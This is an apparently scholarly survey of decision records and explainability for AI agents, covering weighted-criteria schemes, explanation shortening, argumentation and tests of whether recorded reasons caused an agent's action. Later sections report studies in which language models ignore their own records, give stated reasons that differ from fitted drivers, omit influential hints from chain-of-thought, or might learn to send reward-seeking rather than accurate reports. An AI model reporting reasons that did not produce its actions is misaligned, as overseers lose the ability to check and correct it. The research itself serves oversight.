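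A record takes people less work to produce if a language model writes most of it. In 2025, several systems used language models to fill in the entries of a QOC scheme. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) presents one for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote on proposals, typically with digital tokens that determine how much each vote counts. After a vote, the members usually see only how many votes were for and against. If they reject a request for funding, the proposer doesn't know whether they disliked the idea, the budget or the timing.

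In the system Jansen and Verdot propose, the question is always whether to support a proposal, and the options are yes and no. The DAO fixes the criteria and their weights in advance. Each voter, or a language model representing a group of stakeholders, scores from 0 to 100 how well each option satisfies each criterion. The system averages the scores, multiplies the averages by the weights and selects the option with the higher total. It reports the scores for each criterion, so a proposer might learn that her project did well on technical feasibility but badly on financial sustainability.

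This scheme has no constraints. If the company in the delivery example used it with the same two criteria, the agent would choose A, at 120 dollars over budget. The company could add cost as a criterion, but a fast enough offer might still outweigh any overspend.

Jansen and Verdot tested the scheme with three OpenAI models on 102 past decisions by one DAO, which had approved 70 of the proposals. GPT-4-mini agreed with the DAO in 67% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 55% and GPT-5 in 52%. A program that approved every proposal would have agreed in 69% of cases, more than any of the three models. The models also made different kinds of mistakes, if the DAO's votes count as correct. GPT-5 approved only 3 of the 32 proposals that the DAO had rejected, but it rejected 46 of the 70 that the DAO had approved.

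Jansen and Verdot also calculated a penalty for these disagreements, counting a wrong approval ten times as much as a wrong rejection. GPT-5 had the lowest penalty, 76, but rejecting every proposal would have given a penalty of only 70. The test therefore provides little evidence that the scheme leads to good decisions, although a DAO's past votes may not be a reliable standard for judging them.

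Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, use the term *explainability barrier* for the general idea. Below the barrier, a language model supplies options, criteria and scores by a process nobody can follow. Above it, a fixed procedure combines them in a way anyone can check. They aim to move as much of the decision as possible above the barrier. They ran seven models on what appear to be the same 102 proposals, and the number of approvals ranged from 27 to 97. Since the models worked within the same scheme, these differences must come largely from what they entered.

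The same division of labour works for other kinds of analysis. In Pehlke and Jansen (2025), *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, language models estimate how strongly the factors in a system influence each other, and ordinary code then works out which factors drive the rest. The researchers ran this process 100 times on a case that a human study had already analysed, about clothing shipments from China to the Nordic countries. On average, the models found 55.5% of that study's 26 factors. They gave the factors they found the same role as the study did about 57% of the time.

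In *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, Jansen (2026) trained language models to use QOC in the reasoning they write before answering. The models do the arithmetic themselves, and their reliability depends heavily on their size. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), got all the calculations right in only 2 of 100 test cases. The largest, with 27 billion, did so in 95.

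Another language model then compared each model's answers from before and after this training. It preferred the smallest model's new answers in 98 of 100 cases, although nearly all the sums behind them were wrong. An answer that reads well is therefore no evidence that the record supports it. Using ordinary code for the sums avoids these arithmetic errors.

These tests compared the systems' results with human results, or used another language model as a judge. None of them measured whether people understood the decisions better with the record than without it.

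### Decision-centric design

An autonomous agent makes many small choices as it works, such as whether to answer, ask the user a question, look something up or use a tool. A language model often makes such a choice in the same step as it writes its text. If the result is bad, an engineer can't easily tell whether the model misjudged the situation, chose the wrong action or carried out the right action badly. In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, Sun (2026) proposes separating these three steps.

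The basic unit of this design is a *decision point*, written (A, c, δ). A is a finite set of *actions*. The *context*, c, is the information relevant to choosing among them, including the conversation so far, retrieved documents, estimates, and limits on money or time. The *decision function*, δ, picks an action from this information, and it always picks the same one if the context is the same. A common version is

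δ(c) = the action a in F(c) with the highest U(a, c)

where F(c) is the set of actions that the context permits and U is a measure of how good an action is. This matches the rule in the delivery example, with the offers as actions, the budget determining F(c) and the weighted total as U. The context also includes the evidence behind the scores, which a decision record might omit. The function can be simpler, too. It might just tell the agent to ask a question whenever the estimated chance that it has enough information falls below some threshold.

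Sun tested the design on three tasks. In one, a small language model had to create a calendar event from a request that could lack up to four details, such as the date or the duration. It could ask for the missing details or create the event straight away. When a separate step checked whether the details were complete and a fixed rule then chose the action, the system succeeded every time. When the model handled everything at once, it succeeded in 60% of runs with three details missing and 10% with four.

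With a different language model, the system did worse when one detail was missing than when two were. Because the steps were separate, Sun could see what had gone wrong. In the main failures, the system correctly identified that the duration was missing and correctly decided to ask, but then asked about something it already knew, such as the start time. After Sun restricted the questions to the missing details, the success rate with one missing detail rose from 75% to 100%. An engineer repairing a system needs to know which part to change, and the record showed that the decision to ask was not at fault.

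In another task, the system had to decide whether the passages it had retrieved were enough to answer a question or it should fetch more. For questions whose answer appeared only in later passages, separating the estimate from the choice raised the success rate from under 15% to over 85%. In 64% of its failures, the model that handled both together wrote that the answer was missing but fetched no more passages. The success rate alone exaggerates the benefit, because a program that always fetched as many passages as possible would have found all these answers. Unlike such a program, the explicit rule often stopped early when the first passages were enough.

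The remaining task was to find a person in a database from a partial description. In the hardest version, the explicit system always succeeded, while a model with the same policy written into its instructions succeeded 35% of the time. But Sun explains that a failed attempt could also rule out other candidates, and that only the explicit system kept track of this, so the result shows the value of keeping the context up to date more than the value of a formal rule.

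### Checking the rule and disputing the entries

The form of the record has some advantages regardless of who fills it in. Comparing two options takes at most one line per criterion, even if a network performed billions of operations to produce the scores. With two criteria the comparison fits into a sentence, though a record with forty would need shortening. Anyone who has the entries can also rerun the rule with a calculator, without access to the network. This would expose the wrong sums that Jansen found, but it would not show whether the scores were right or whether the agent had acted on the record.

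The record also gives people something specific to dispute. Ouerdane argues that preferences have no ground truth to discover, so an explanation of a choice should be open to challenge. Someone might reject one of its premises, dispute the conclusion or ask what justifies the rule that connects them. In the delivery example, a manager could say that B deserves a lower score for emissions, that speed should count for less, or that the agent should have asked for more offers.

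She could also object that C is 150 dollars cheaper than B but gets no credit for it, because cost appears only as a constraint. Suppose the company adds low cost as a criterion with a weight of 0.2 and reduces the other weights in proportion, to 0.48 for speed and 0.32 for emissions. If B scores 5 on cost and C scores 8, B totals 6.12 and C totals 6.4, so the agent would choose C. The company still has to decide whether savings within budget should count, but the manager can show that the choice depends on that decision.

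## How a long comparison is cut down to a readable explanation

Comparing two options in a record with forty criteria can take forty lines, and few people would read them all. An algorithm can select the lines worth reporting, but it has to leave most of them out, and readers may draw false conclusions from the lines it keeps.

### The smallest set that outweighs the disadvantages

Suppose the company now uses six criteria, and the agent prefers offer D to offer E. The last column shows each difference in score multiplied by the criterion's weight.

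| Criterion | Weight | D's score minus E's | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.3 | +5 | +1.5 |
| Reliability | 0.3 | +3 | +0.9 |
| Tracking | 0.1 | +4 | +0.4 |
| Insurance | 0.1 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Low emissions | 0.1 | −8 | −0.8 |
| Little packaging | 0.1 | −6 | −0.6 |

D's advantages add up to 3.0 and its disadvantages to 1.4, so D leads by 1.6. Speed alone is worth 1.5, which is more than all the disadvantages together, so the agent can say that D is faster and that this outweighs its higher emissions and extra packaging. If speed were worth only 1.3, the explanation would need a second advantage.

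To find the smallest set, a program sorts the advantages from largest to smallest and adds them up until the sum exceeds the disadvantages. No other set of the same size has a larger sum, so if the largest advantage isn't enough on its own, no other single advantage is. If speed were 1.3, the program would stop at speed and reliability, which add up to 2.2. Speed and insurance would also be enough, at 1.5. When several sets are equally small, *Generating Explanations to Justify Choice*, a thesis chapter on explaining software's choices, uses the strongest one. Without a rule like this, a company could pick whichever set sounded best.

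If both offers had been equally fast, D would still have won by 0.1, because its other three advantages add up to 1.5. The set is therefore sufficient but not necessary to outweigh the disadvantages. A manager who reads the short explanation may wrongly conclude that E would have won at equal speed. If she then proved that the speed scores were wrong, she might be surprised that the decision stood. The agent could prevent this by adding that E would win only if D were slightly slower than E.

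Sometimes every advantage is needed to justify the choice. *Generating Explanations to Justify Choice* then shortens both sides of the comparison by setting aside the rejected option's largest advantages, one at a time, until a few of its disadvantages outweigh its remaining advantages. In the chapter's example, the software's explanation is that a rejected apartment has a better brand but is farther from the university.

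This form of explanation can mislead. Suppose the apartment's brand counts for 5 in its favor and its other advantages for 1, while its distance counts for 4 against it and its other disadvantages for 2.5. The apartment loses by 6.5 to 6. The program sets the brand aside, finds that the distance (4) outweighs the remaining advantages (1), and mentions only brand and distance. A reader would naturally think that the distance mattered more than the brand, when it mattered less.

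Many comparisons don't need weighing. The thesis chapter tested its method on 113 sets of preferences people had written in their own words, with 144 options and 61 attributes. About 43% of the rejected options were no better than the chosen one in any respect, and another 13% had a value the person had ruled out or disliked. The smallest-set method explained 32%, and 11% needed the two-sided explanation.

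### How much shorter the explanations become

In *MADMAX*, Erwig and Kumar (2021) measured how much a comparison can be shortened. MADMAX is a small programming language for choices with several layers of criteria. In one example, a car buyer compares a Honda with a BMW on price, fuel economy and safety. Her own weights for these criteria count for 60% and experts' weights count for 40%, which gives six lines to compare.

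The Honda loses 1.23 points on fuel economy. Under the buyer's weights, it gains 0.86 on price and 0.44 on safety, or 1.30 in all, so MADMAX reports that these two advantages outweigh the loss. The explanation leaves out what the Honda gains on price and safety under the experts' weights. It is correct, but it doesn't show that the experts' weights alone would have put the BMW ahead, by 50.01 to 49.99. The buyer can see this by asking MADMAX to group the numbers by opinion instead.

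The explanation can also omit other cars that affect the comparison. MADMAX scores each car by its share of the total for all the cars, so adding a Toyota changes how much the differences between the Honda and the BMW count. If the Toyota's price then fell by about $20,480, the BMW would overtake the Honda, although neither the BMW nor the Honda had changed.

Erwig and Kumar measured the saving on randomly generated problems, 20,000 for each limit on the gap between the two best options. Even when the gap was at most 1%, the smallest set left out about 55 to 60% of the lines on average. It left out more when the gap was wider or there were more layers of criteria. The method therefore shortens explanations least for close decisions, where, as they acknowledge, people may need an explanation most.

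A 60% reduction would still leave 16 of 40 lines. The measure also seems to count only the selected advantages, although MADMAX prints the disadvantages as well. In the car example, the smallest set has two of the six lines, but the buyer reads four.

### When the weights are only partly known

These calculations need exact weights, which people often can't give. Suppose that in the earlier choice between B and C, the company says only that speed matters more than low emissions. B has the higher total whenever the weight of speed is above 0.5, so it is preferred under every admissible weighting, meaning every weighting that fits what the company has said. If the company had said only that the weight of speed is at least 0.3, neither offer would be preferred under every admissible weighting.

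A program can't explain such a preference by showing the weights, because many different weights are possible. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) instead proposes a chain of intermediate options, each differing from the next on only two criteria. Its example is someone who has to rent an office.

| Office | Commute | Gym | Size | Cost |
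|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 45 minutes | no | 450 m² | €5,000 |
| Imaginary | 15 minutes | no | 450 m² | €12,500 |
| Rejected | 15 minutes | yes | 180 m² | €12,500 |

The person has already compared a few made-up offices, each with a good or a poor value on every criterion. Her answers amount to three statements:

- A short commute and a large size together count for at least as much as a gym and a low cost.
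- A low cost counts for at least as much as a gym and a large size.
- A gym and a large size count for at least as much as a short commute.

The recommended office is better on size and cost, and the rejected one is better on commute and gym. None of the three statements compares the first pair of advantages with the second, so the chain links the two offices through the imaginary one. The recommended office is at least as good as the imaginary office because a low cost counts for at least as much as a short commute. The imaginary office is at least as good as the rejected one because a large size counts for at least as much as a gym.

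The chain doesn't show where these two comparisons come from. The comparison of cost with commute follows from the second and third statements. If we replace cost with commute in the first statement, commute and size count for at least as much as gym and commute. Commute is on both sides, so size counts for at least as much as gym. The person never said this directly, but if she disagrees with it, at least one of her earlier answers must be wrong. The chain alone doesn't show which.

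Some valid preferences have no chain of this kind. For example, it follows from the first statement that a large, expensive office with a short commute and a gym is at least as good as a cheap one without these advantages. But no single advantage makes up for the higher cost, so no series of two-criterion steps connects the two offices.

A chain can also be too long to read. Belahcene and colleagues show that if the person's answers use only two levels for each criterion, the chain's length need not exceed two more than half the number of criteria, which is 22 for forty criteria. With more levels, even the shortest chain can be arbitrarily long, although each step remains easy.

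*From Preference Elicitation to Explaining Decisions* (Ouerdane, 2022) describes a method that matches groups of advantages with groups of disadvantages. For example, someone might prefer free breakfast and wifi to a swimming pool, and a hotel near the city to a sports hall and a low tourist tax. Together, these preferences explain why they should choose a hotel near the city with free breakfast and wifi over one with the other three benefits. To keep each step simple, the method can require that at least one side of each match contain a single item. Under this restriction, more than three quarters of comparisons with six criteria have an explanation.

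When no chain of certain steps exists, Ouerdane and colleagues suggest adding steps that hold under only some of the admissible weightings. The user can accept or reject each of these steps, which gives the program more information about her preferences. This works only if she knows which steps are guesses. Otherwise, she may mistake them for consequences of what she has already said.

### Fewer facts can be harder to follow

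Leaving out a fact can also make an explanation harder to understand. In *Justifying Dominating Options when Preferential Information is Incomplete*, Labreuche, Maudet and Ouerdane give an example with four numbered criteria. The relations between the criteria have the same form as the three statements about offices, so we can retell the example in terms of offices.

Suppose one office is better on gym, size and cost, and another is better only on commute. The person has already said that a gym and a large size make up for the commute, so the first office wins even without its lower cost. A program could leave out the gym and mention only size and cost. But the reader would then have to allow for the possibility that the second office has the gym. She would need to see that size and cost outweigh commute and gym, and that comparison took two steps and an imaginary office to explain.

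The algorithm of Labreuche and colleagues therefore keeps the gym. It grades every deduction by difficulty, from repeating one of the person's statements to adding up several, some more than once. It first minimises the number of the hardest deductions and uses the number of facts as its last criterion.

Their program also gives less detail when a decision is clear. If the criteria that favour an option are certain to have a combined weight above a threshold set by the designer, it reports only that the option wins by a "large majority", and gives the details if the user asks. A user who cares mainly about the criterion on which the option lost might not know to ask.

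Omissions can also be deliberate. Ouerdane considers a jury that wants to show, without publishing its votes, that it judged all candidates by the same procedure. The jury's five members have accepted three of six candidates. For every pair of an accepted and a refused candidate, the jury names a juror who approved only the accepted one. Partial information about three jurors' rankings covers all nine pairs. This proves that a consistent procedure could have produced the result, though other procedures would also fit. It doesn't tell a refused candidate why the jury refused her.

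### Arguments and objections

A choice can also rest on arguments instead of scores. An argumentation program takes a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, and works out which can be accepted together. A set of arguments is *admissible* if its members don't attack one another and they attack every argument that attacks any of them.

In Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, a financial adviser recommends bonds to a client who wants stability and low risk. We can write the case for bonds as five arguments:

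1. Choose bonds, because they meet both goals.
2. Bonds may not be stable. (This attacks 1.)
3. Bonds bring a regular income, which makes them stable. (This attacks 2.)
4. Bonds may be risky. (This attacks 1.)
5. Bonds are diverse, so the risk is low. (This attacks 4.)

Arguments 1, 3 and 5 form an admissible set. To explain the recommendation, the program presents a dispute in which one side defends bonds and the other raises objections until it has none left. Fan and Toni prove that good options correspond to arguments in admissible sets under several definitions of "good", such as meeting every goal, or meeting every goal that any option meets.

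They also define a *lean* explanation, for people who don't need the reasoning. Here it would be that bonds meet both goals. However, the client can't tell from it that the claim of stability depends on a regular income. If she has the whole dispute and learns that the issuer has stopped paying interest, she can use this to attack argument 3. Unless someone answers her, argument 3 fails, and so does the recommendation.

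Even the whole dispute leaves out any point that nobody raised. If no one mentions inflation, the defender of bonds wins without discussing it, and the dispute still looks complete. In this simple form, attacks also don't differ in strength, so a trivial objection needs an answer as much as a serious one.

A language model can supply the arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) use this approach to check claims in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. In *ArgLLM-App*, Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) present a web application that uses it for questions with two possible answers. It displays the explanation for an answer so that users can find and contest mistakes, and it can draw on trusted outside sources.

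This invented example shows how a user's objection could change an answer. A model assesses the claim that a delivery will arrive on time. It writes one argument for the claim, with a strength of 0.8, and one against it, with a strength of 0.6. A fixed rule gives the claim a starting score of 0.5. Since the supporting argument is stronger by 0.2, the rule moves the score 20% of the way towards 1, to 0.6. The system accepts any claim that scores above 0.5.

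Suppose the user notices that the supporting argument relies on an old timetable and lowers the argument's strength to 0.3. The opposing argument is now stronger by 0.3, so the rule moves the score 30% of the way from 0.5 towards 0. The result is 0.35, and the system rejects the claim.

The user can check the calculation but not where the arguments' strengths came from, and the same is true of the scores that language models enter in a decision record. She can also correct a bad argument more easily than notice a missing one.

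### Planning again with the user's alternative

When an autonomous agent plans a series of actions, changing the first step can change all the later ones. If the agent's overseer asks why it didn't follow her plan instead, a planning program can answer by adding her alternative as a constraint, planning again and comparing the two plans.

Suppose a rescue robot has to photograph a building, deliver a first-aid package to a casualty and then refuel. The building is 5 minutes from the robot's starting point, and the casualty is 9. The building and the casualty are 6 minutes apart. The fuel station is 4 minutes from the casualty and 8 from the building. The program looks for the shortest total time, so it sends the robot to the building first. The overseer asks why it doesn't deliver the package first.

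| Plan | Package arrives after | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Building, casualty, fuel | 11 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Casualty, building, fuel | 9 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Casualty, fuel | 9 minutes | 13 minutes |

With the new constraint, the best plan takes 23 minutes, so the program can answer that delivering first would take 8 minutes longer. This is true but leaves out that the package would arrive 2 minutes sooner. The program compares plans by the quantity it was already minimising, while the overseer may have asked because she cares about something else. A list of every difference between the plans would avoid the omission, but for long plans the list would also need shortening.

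The answer also depends on how the program interprets her question. If she is willing to skip the photographs, her alternative takes only 13 minutes. If she wants all three tasks but the robot can travel for only 20 minutes before refuelling, no plan satisfies her constraint. The program should then report that her plan is impossible rather than slower.

For large problems, planning programs often return a good plan without proving it is the best. The second search may then find a better plan than the original, which would mean the overseer was right. It may also miss a good version of her alternative and make her idea look worse than it is. A well-designed program would report whether it had proved that each plan was the best available.

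Even a correct comparison doesn't show that the program evaluated the overseer's alternative before she asked. It may have found its own plan without evaluating any that began with the casualty. Both plans also rely on the same map. If the map shows a closed road as open, the program may recommend the wrong plan, and nothing in the comparison would lead her to suspect it.

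## Whether the recorded reasons produced the action

A planning program can present a correct comparison that played no part in its choice. Likewise, the scores and sums in a decision record may be right even if the agent chose on some other basis. Davidson's requirement that a reason cause the action it explains therefore applies to records too. Whether a record meets this requirement depends mainly on how the system connects the record to the action.

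### Testing a record

Suppose the delivery agent chose offer B over offer C, and its record gives B a total of 6.4 and C a total of 6.0. The manager doesn't know that the agent follows its record only if the totals differ by at least 0.5. If they are closer, it takes whichever offer is listed first, which in this case was B. The manager can test the record in several ways.

| Test | What the manager does | What happens |
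|---|---|---|
| Change an entry | Lowers B's speed score from 6 to 3, so its total falls to 4.6 | The agent switches to C, as the record implies |
| Change a suspected hidden influence | Puts C first in the list | The agent switches to C, but the record still favours B |
| Predict new choices | Uses the record to predict 100 further choices | The predictions are right 95 times |

Changing an entry makes the record look faithful, although the record did not decide the original choice. A smaller change would have exposed this. If the manager raises C's speed score from 4 to 5, the record favours C by 0.2, but the agent still takes B. So this test shows only that a particular change to an entry can affect the action, and doesn't rule out other influences.

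Reversing the list reveals the hidden influence, but the manager has to suspect that the order matters before she can test for it. If she suspects the suppliers' names and tests those instead, she will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the record is complete.

The predictions succeed because the record and the agent usually agree. Suppose the totals are at least 0.5 apart in 90 of the 100 choices, and the better offer comes first in half of the other ten. The record then predicts 95 choices correctly and is wrong only about close ones. The lender's false explanation, which cited debt when the network used the district, also predicted 95 of 100 decisions.

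People may also predict an agent's choices well without its record. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests in two phases whether people and language models predict a model's behaviour better after reading its explanation. An improvement shows that the explanation is informative, but the stated reasons could be correlated with the behaviour without having produced it.

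### When a rule computes the choice

The recorded reasons are most closely connected to the action when ordinary code applies the rule to the record and the system carries out the result, as in Sun's design. A reader who can inspect the code knows from how the system works that the scores, weights and limits determined the selection, and doesn't have to infer it.

The manager can't conclude that the entries are correct, and a network that supplies them still influences the choice. She also needs evidence that the system took the action the rule selected. Sun notes that a language model may carry out the chosen action, and its output can vary. If the rule selects B, she should compare the record with the order the agent placed.

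If a language model fills in the record and then reads it to make the decision, the record looks the same, but no code forces the model to follow it. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 models follow such records, using tasks in which a completed record implies exactly one correct decision.

In one task, a model graded a student's chemistry answer. It marked six to eight statements about the answer as true or false, each worth points, and then gave a total score. The researchers changed some of the true/false marks and asked for the score again. In the other tasks, the records were a query over a table, a step-by-step trace of a computer program, and answers to questions about a factual claim.

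Somov and colleagues measured how often a model's decision matched its record, and then how often it matched the record both before and after the change. On three of the four tasks, the second figure was on average around 20 percentage points lower. Agreement between a record and a decision is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on the record.

The largest drop was for Qwen3-235B, the biggest model tested, on computer programs. Its output matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but matched both the original and the edited trace in only 16%. A model that is good at reading code can work out the output from the program and ignore the trace. In the grading task, where the score is hard to guess without adding up the points, larger models mostly followed the record better. Llama 3.1 70B's match rate fell only from 70% to 64%.

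The models also tended to follow an edit more reliably when it introduced an error into a correct record than when it corrected a wrong one. This is awkward for human oversight, because a person who edits a record usually wants to correct it.

Some of these failures were arithmetic errors. To separate them from cases in which a model ignored its record, Somov and colleagues had eight models pass the record to an external program that computed the decision. The gap then fell below 3 percentage points in most combinations of model and task. Each model now only had to copy the record into its request, which is much easier than applying the rule. Some small models still failed at this, and one had a gap of 26 points in the grading task.

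Telling a model to treat the record as the ultimate truth worked less well, improving some results and worsening others. The study tested open models, most of moderate size, with the Qwen models' built-in reasoning switched off, so newer systems may do better. But a company that can write down its rule has little reason to leave the calculation to a language model.

### When the record comes afterwards

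A network or another program can also write the record after the network has acted. Such a record can't have caused the action. It may still describe the cause correctly, as a person's recollection can, but the reader needs separate evidence for that. Without that evidence, the reader can conclude only that the choice can be justified, provided the entries are true and the criteria reasonable.

Even that may mean little if the writer can set the weights after seeing the outcome, because she can then avoid the kind of mismatch that alerted the customer in C-203/22. The delivery record's weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for low emissions favour B. If the agent had chosen C, the writer could swap the two weights, which would give C 7.0 and B 6.6. Both records would contain accurate scores and correct sums, so she could produce a record that fits whether the agent chose B or C.

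A company can prevent this by fixing the weights in advance. A record written afterwards can then contradict the action, which would show that something else influenced the agent. If there is no contradiction, the record has passed a test it could have failed, though the agent may still have chosen B because of its place in the list.

Checking the entries against their sources also doesn't show whether the recorded reasons produced the action. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to act for a user without being misled by other parties. For some tasks, the training rewards both the right decision and a rationale supported by the evidence it cites. The training raised a "faithfulness" score by up to 49 percentage points, but that score only measures whether each statement, taken separately, is supported by its source. The researchers note that it doesn't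 measure whether the stated reasons together justify the decision. It also doesn't measure whether they caused it. "B has never missed a deadline" could be true and well sourced even if the agent didn't use that fact to decide.

### When researchers fit a record to the choices

Researchers can also try to recover a network's criteria without asking it for reasons. They observe many of its choices and look for the weighting of criteria that best reproduces them. The result resembles a decision record, but the weights are estimates of how the network behaves, not inputs to its decisions.

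*XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare language models with people. The researchers asked five models to divide a day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities, with the constraint that the times add up to 1,440 minutes. The prompts described 4,307 people from the American Time Use Survey, and the researchers compared the models' answers with how those people actually spent their days.

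The formula assumes that a person places a value on each activity, and that the benefit of an activity is its value multiplied by the natural logarithm of the minutes spent on it. An extra minute adds roughly the value divided by the minutes already spent. In the best division of the day, an extra minute would add the same benefit to every activity, so the times are proportional to the values. Someone with values of 2 for work, 2 for leisure, 5 for sleep and 3 for the rest would spend 240, 240, 600 and 360 minutes on them. The fitted weights show how characteristics such as age, education or having a spouse raise or lower these values.

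Qi and colleagues compared the weights fitted to each model with those fitted to people. Their measure is 1 when the patterns are the same and negative when they are roughly opposite. Claude 3.7 came closest to people, scoring 0.78 for work, while Qwen-2.5 had negative scores for work, leisure and sleep. Among people, having a spouse at home had a weight of −0.236 for work, meaning less time at work relative to other activities. For GPT-4o, the weight was 0.046. Comparing average times alone would not have shown which characteristics accounted for such differences.

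The researchers then gave two models passages from academic papers about how people spend their time. For marital status, GPT-4o's similarity to people rose from 0.28 to 0.74, but DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.70 to about −0.02. So a fitted record can suggest where to intervene, but the intervention may make a model less similar to people.

Qi and colleagues warn that the weights depend on the form of the model they assumed and can be biased by omitted variables. The weight on marital status may be an example. The prompt template in their appendix gives a person's gender, age, race, education and income, but not marital status. If the researchers used this template unchanged, the language models had no information about who was married. Yet the fit gives Claude 3.7 a weight of −0.210 on marital status for leisure, well outside the margin of error. This weight might reflect something else married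 people have in common, such as their ages, if the formula doesn't fully capture the effect of age.

The researchers also checked whether changing the mix of people in the sample changed the weights. Altering the racial mix, for instance, changed the weights by about 15%, compared with 75% for an ordinary regression. This stability makes the weights more useful for prediction, but a stable weight can still belong to a factor the network didn't use.

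*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares a fitted record with the reason a model gives. Freedman and Toni asked models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither was better on all four. The model had to give its choice and the most important attribute, for example "A. Safety."

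For each model and theme, the researchers fitted weights to the answers on 400 problems and tested them on 100 others. They counted low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1. An attribute's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options' values on that attribute. The weights in this example are invented.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
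|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | +1 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Safety | low | high | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Adherence | medium | low | +1 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Durability | medium | medium | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.3, which logistic regression converts to a 57% probability that the model will choose A, leaving aside any general tendency to pick the option labelled A. Efficacy contributes most in A's favour, so it is the main driver of the choice. If the model answers "A. Adherence.", its stated reason differs from the fitted one, efficacy.

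Across the three themes and eight model settings, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems. Perfect prediction was impossible because the models sometimes changed their choice when the researchers reordered the attributes, swapped the options or asked again. The attribute a model named matched the fitted driver in only 61.0% of cases. The researchers also asked each model separately to score how decisive every attribute was, but the highest-scoring attribute matched the driver about as often (61.3%).

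Some mismatches mean little, because there may be no clear main reason when two attributes contribute almost equally. The named attribute and the driver differed in 42% of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, and in 11% of cases where those contributions were furthest apart.

Freedman and Toni then took 314 cases where the fitted driver differed from the attribute the model had named, removed one or the other from the problem, and asked again. Removing the fitted driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. The fitted record was thus better at identifying what mattered, but removing its main reason left about two in five choices unchanged. The named attributes often mattered too, so the models' reports were not simply invented.

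The researchers call the fitted weights a reconstruction of the decision, not direct access to the truth about it. They tested artificial choices between two options, so their results don't show that the weights hold in richer settings. A reader can use such a record to predict similar choices and to decide which influences to test, but she can't infer from it that the network computes a weighted sum, or that the main reason on average was the reason for the particular decision she is examining.

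### When reports feed back into behaviour

A network's reports can also become part of what controls it. An early example is Causal Self-Talk, a method that Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz developed at DeepMind (*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, 2022). They trained an agent in a simulated building with a middle room and four outer rooms. Each outer room held a duck with an invented label, such as "dax" or "gavagai", and the agent earned a reward for finding the duck with a given label. The ducks usually kept their labels between searches, so the agent could do better by remembering which label was in which room.

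The method adds a report to the agent's ordinary operation and then makes the agent depend on it:

1. As the agent moves around, it stores information about the ducks in its memory.
2. An added part of the network, called a decoder, turns the memory into a message about where the labels are. The researchers train it on the true locations.
3. The agent receives the message as part of its input at the next step.
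4. At some moments in training, the researchers replace the agent's memory with its memory from the start of the episode, but leave the message in place.
5. They train the agent to act well after this reset. The message is then its only source for what it had learned, so the network learns to use it.

The reset is crucial because the memory already contains the information in the message, so without a reset the network can ignore the message when it is fed back. A decoder alone, like a probe, doesn't show whether the agent uses what is in its memory.

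Roy and colleagues measure a report's *correlational faithfulness*, the degree to which the agent behaves consistently with it, and its *causal faithfulness*, the degree to which changing the report changes the behaviour to match. To measure causal faithfulness, they inserted a message that the duck was in a randomly chosen room and checked whether the agent went there next.

All the agents' ordinary reports fitted their behaviour about equally well. But agents whose messages were merely fed back followed planted messages only slightly more often than chance, while agents trained with resets followed them much more often. When the messages listed all four locations, training with resets worked whether the researchers trained the agent to earn rewards after a reset, to imitate its normal behaviour, or to restore its normal memory. When the messages were sentences, training for reward worked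 best, imitation had a moderate effect, and restoring the memory failed.

However, planting a message effectively required resetting the memory at the same time. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can act on its reports when its memory has been reset. In normal operation, the memory and the message contain the same information, so either could guide the agent. The message must also contain everything relevant, which is unrealistic in a more complicated setting. Here it covered only beliefs about the ducks, not goals or plans.

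Roy and colleagues add that training for reward may have worked so well because accurate messages also helped the agent earn rewards in this task. When accuracy and reward conflict, an agent might learn to send whatever message earns the most reward.

More recent research on language models often trains the report to fit the behaviour instead. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model answers a question and a modified version of it, then writes several explanations of its answer to the original. A simulator uses each explanation to predict the model's answer to the modified version, and training favours the explanations that lead to correct predictions.

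Training a model to explain itself faithfully has no fixed set of correct answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that an explanation's faithfulness depends on how a particular model's decisions change under intervention. An explanation that is right for one model may be wrong for another, or for the same model after more training. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore trains on constructed explanations that are more faithful than the model's own, without claiming that they are fully faithful.

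Somov and colleagues instead tried to make behaviour follow the record. They trained two models to prefer answers that followed an edited record over answers that ignored it. In the grading task, Qwen-3 8B followed its record both before and after the record was edited in 73% of cases, up from 52%. But when the same model checked factual claims, this share went from 31% to 29%, even though its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own unedited records rose from 72% to 93%. Accuracy and agreement can therefore improve without the records gaining more control over the model's decisions.

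### Free-text reasoning as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a *chain of thought*, is like a decision record without fixed entries. The model takes it as input while writing the answer, so it can influence the result. But no rule connects the text to the answer, so a reader can't remove one reason and recalculate the result, as she could with one criterion in a weighted sum.

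Researchers often test this kind of record by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the answer, a complete record should mention it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models often failed to acknowledge such hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model, and checked both the reasoning and the final answer for mentions of the hint.

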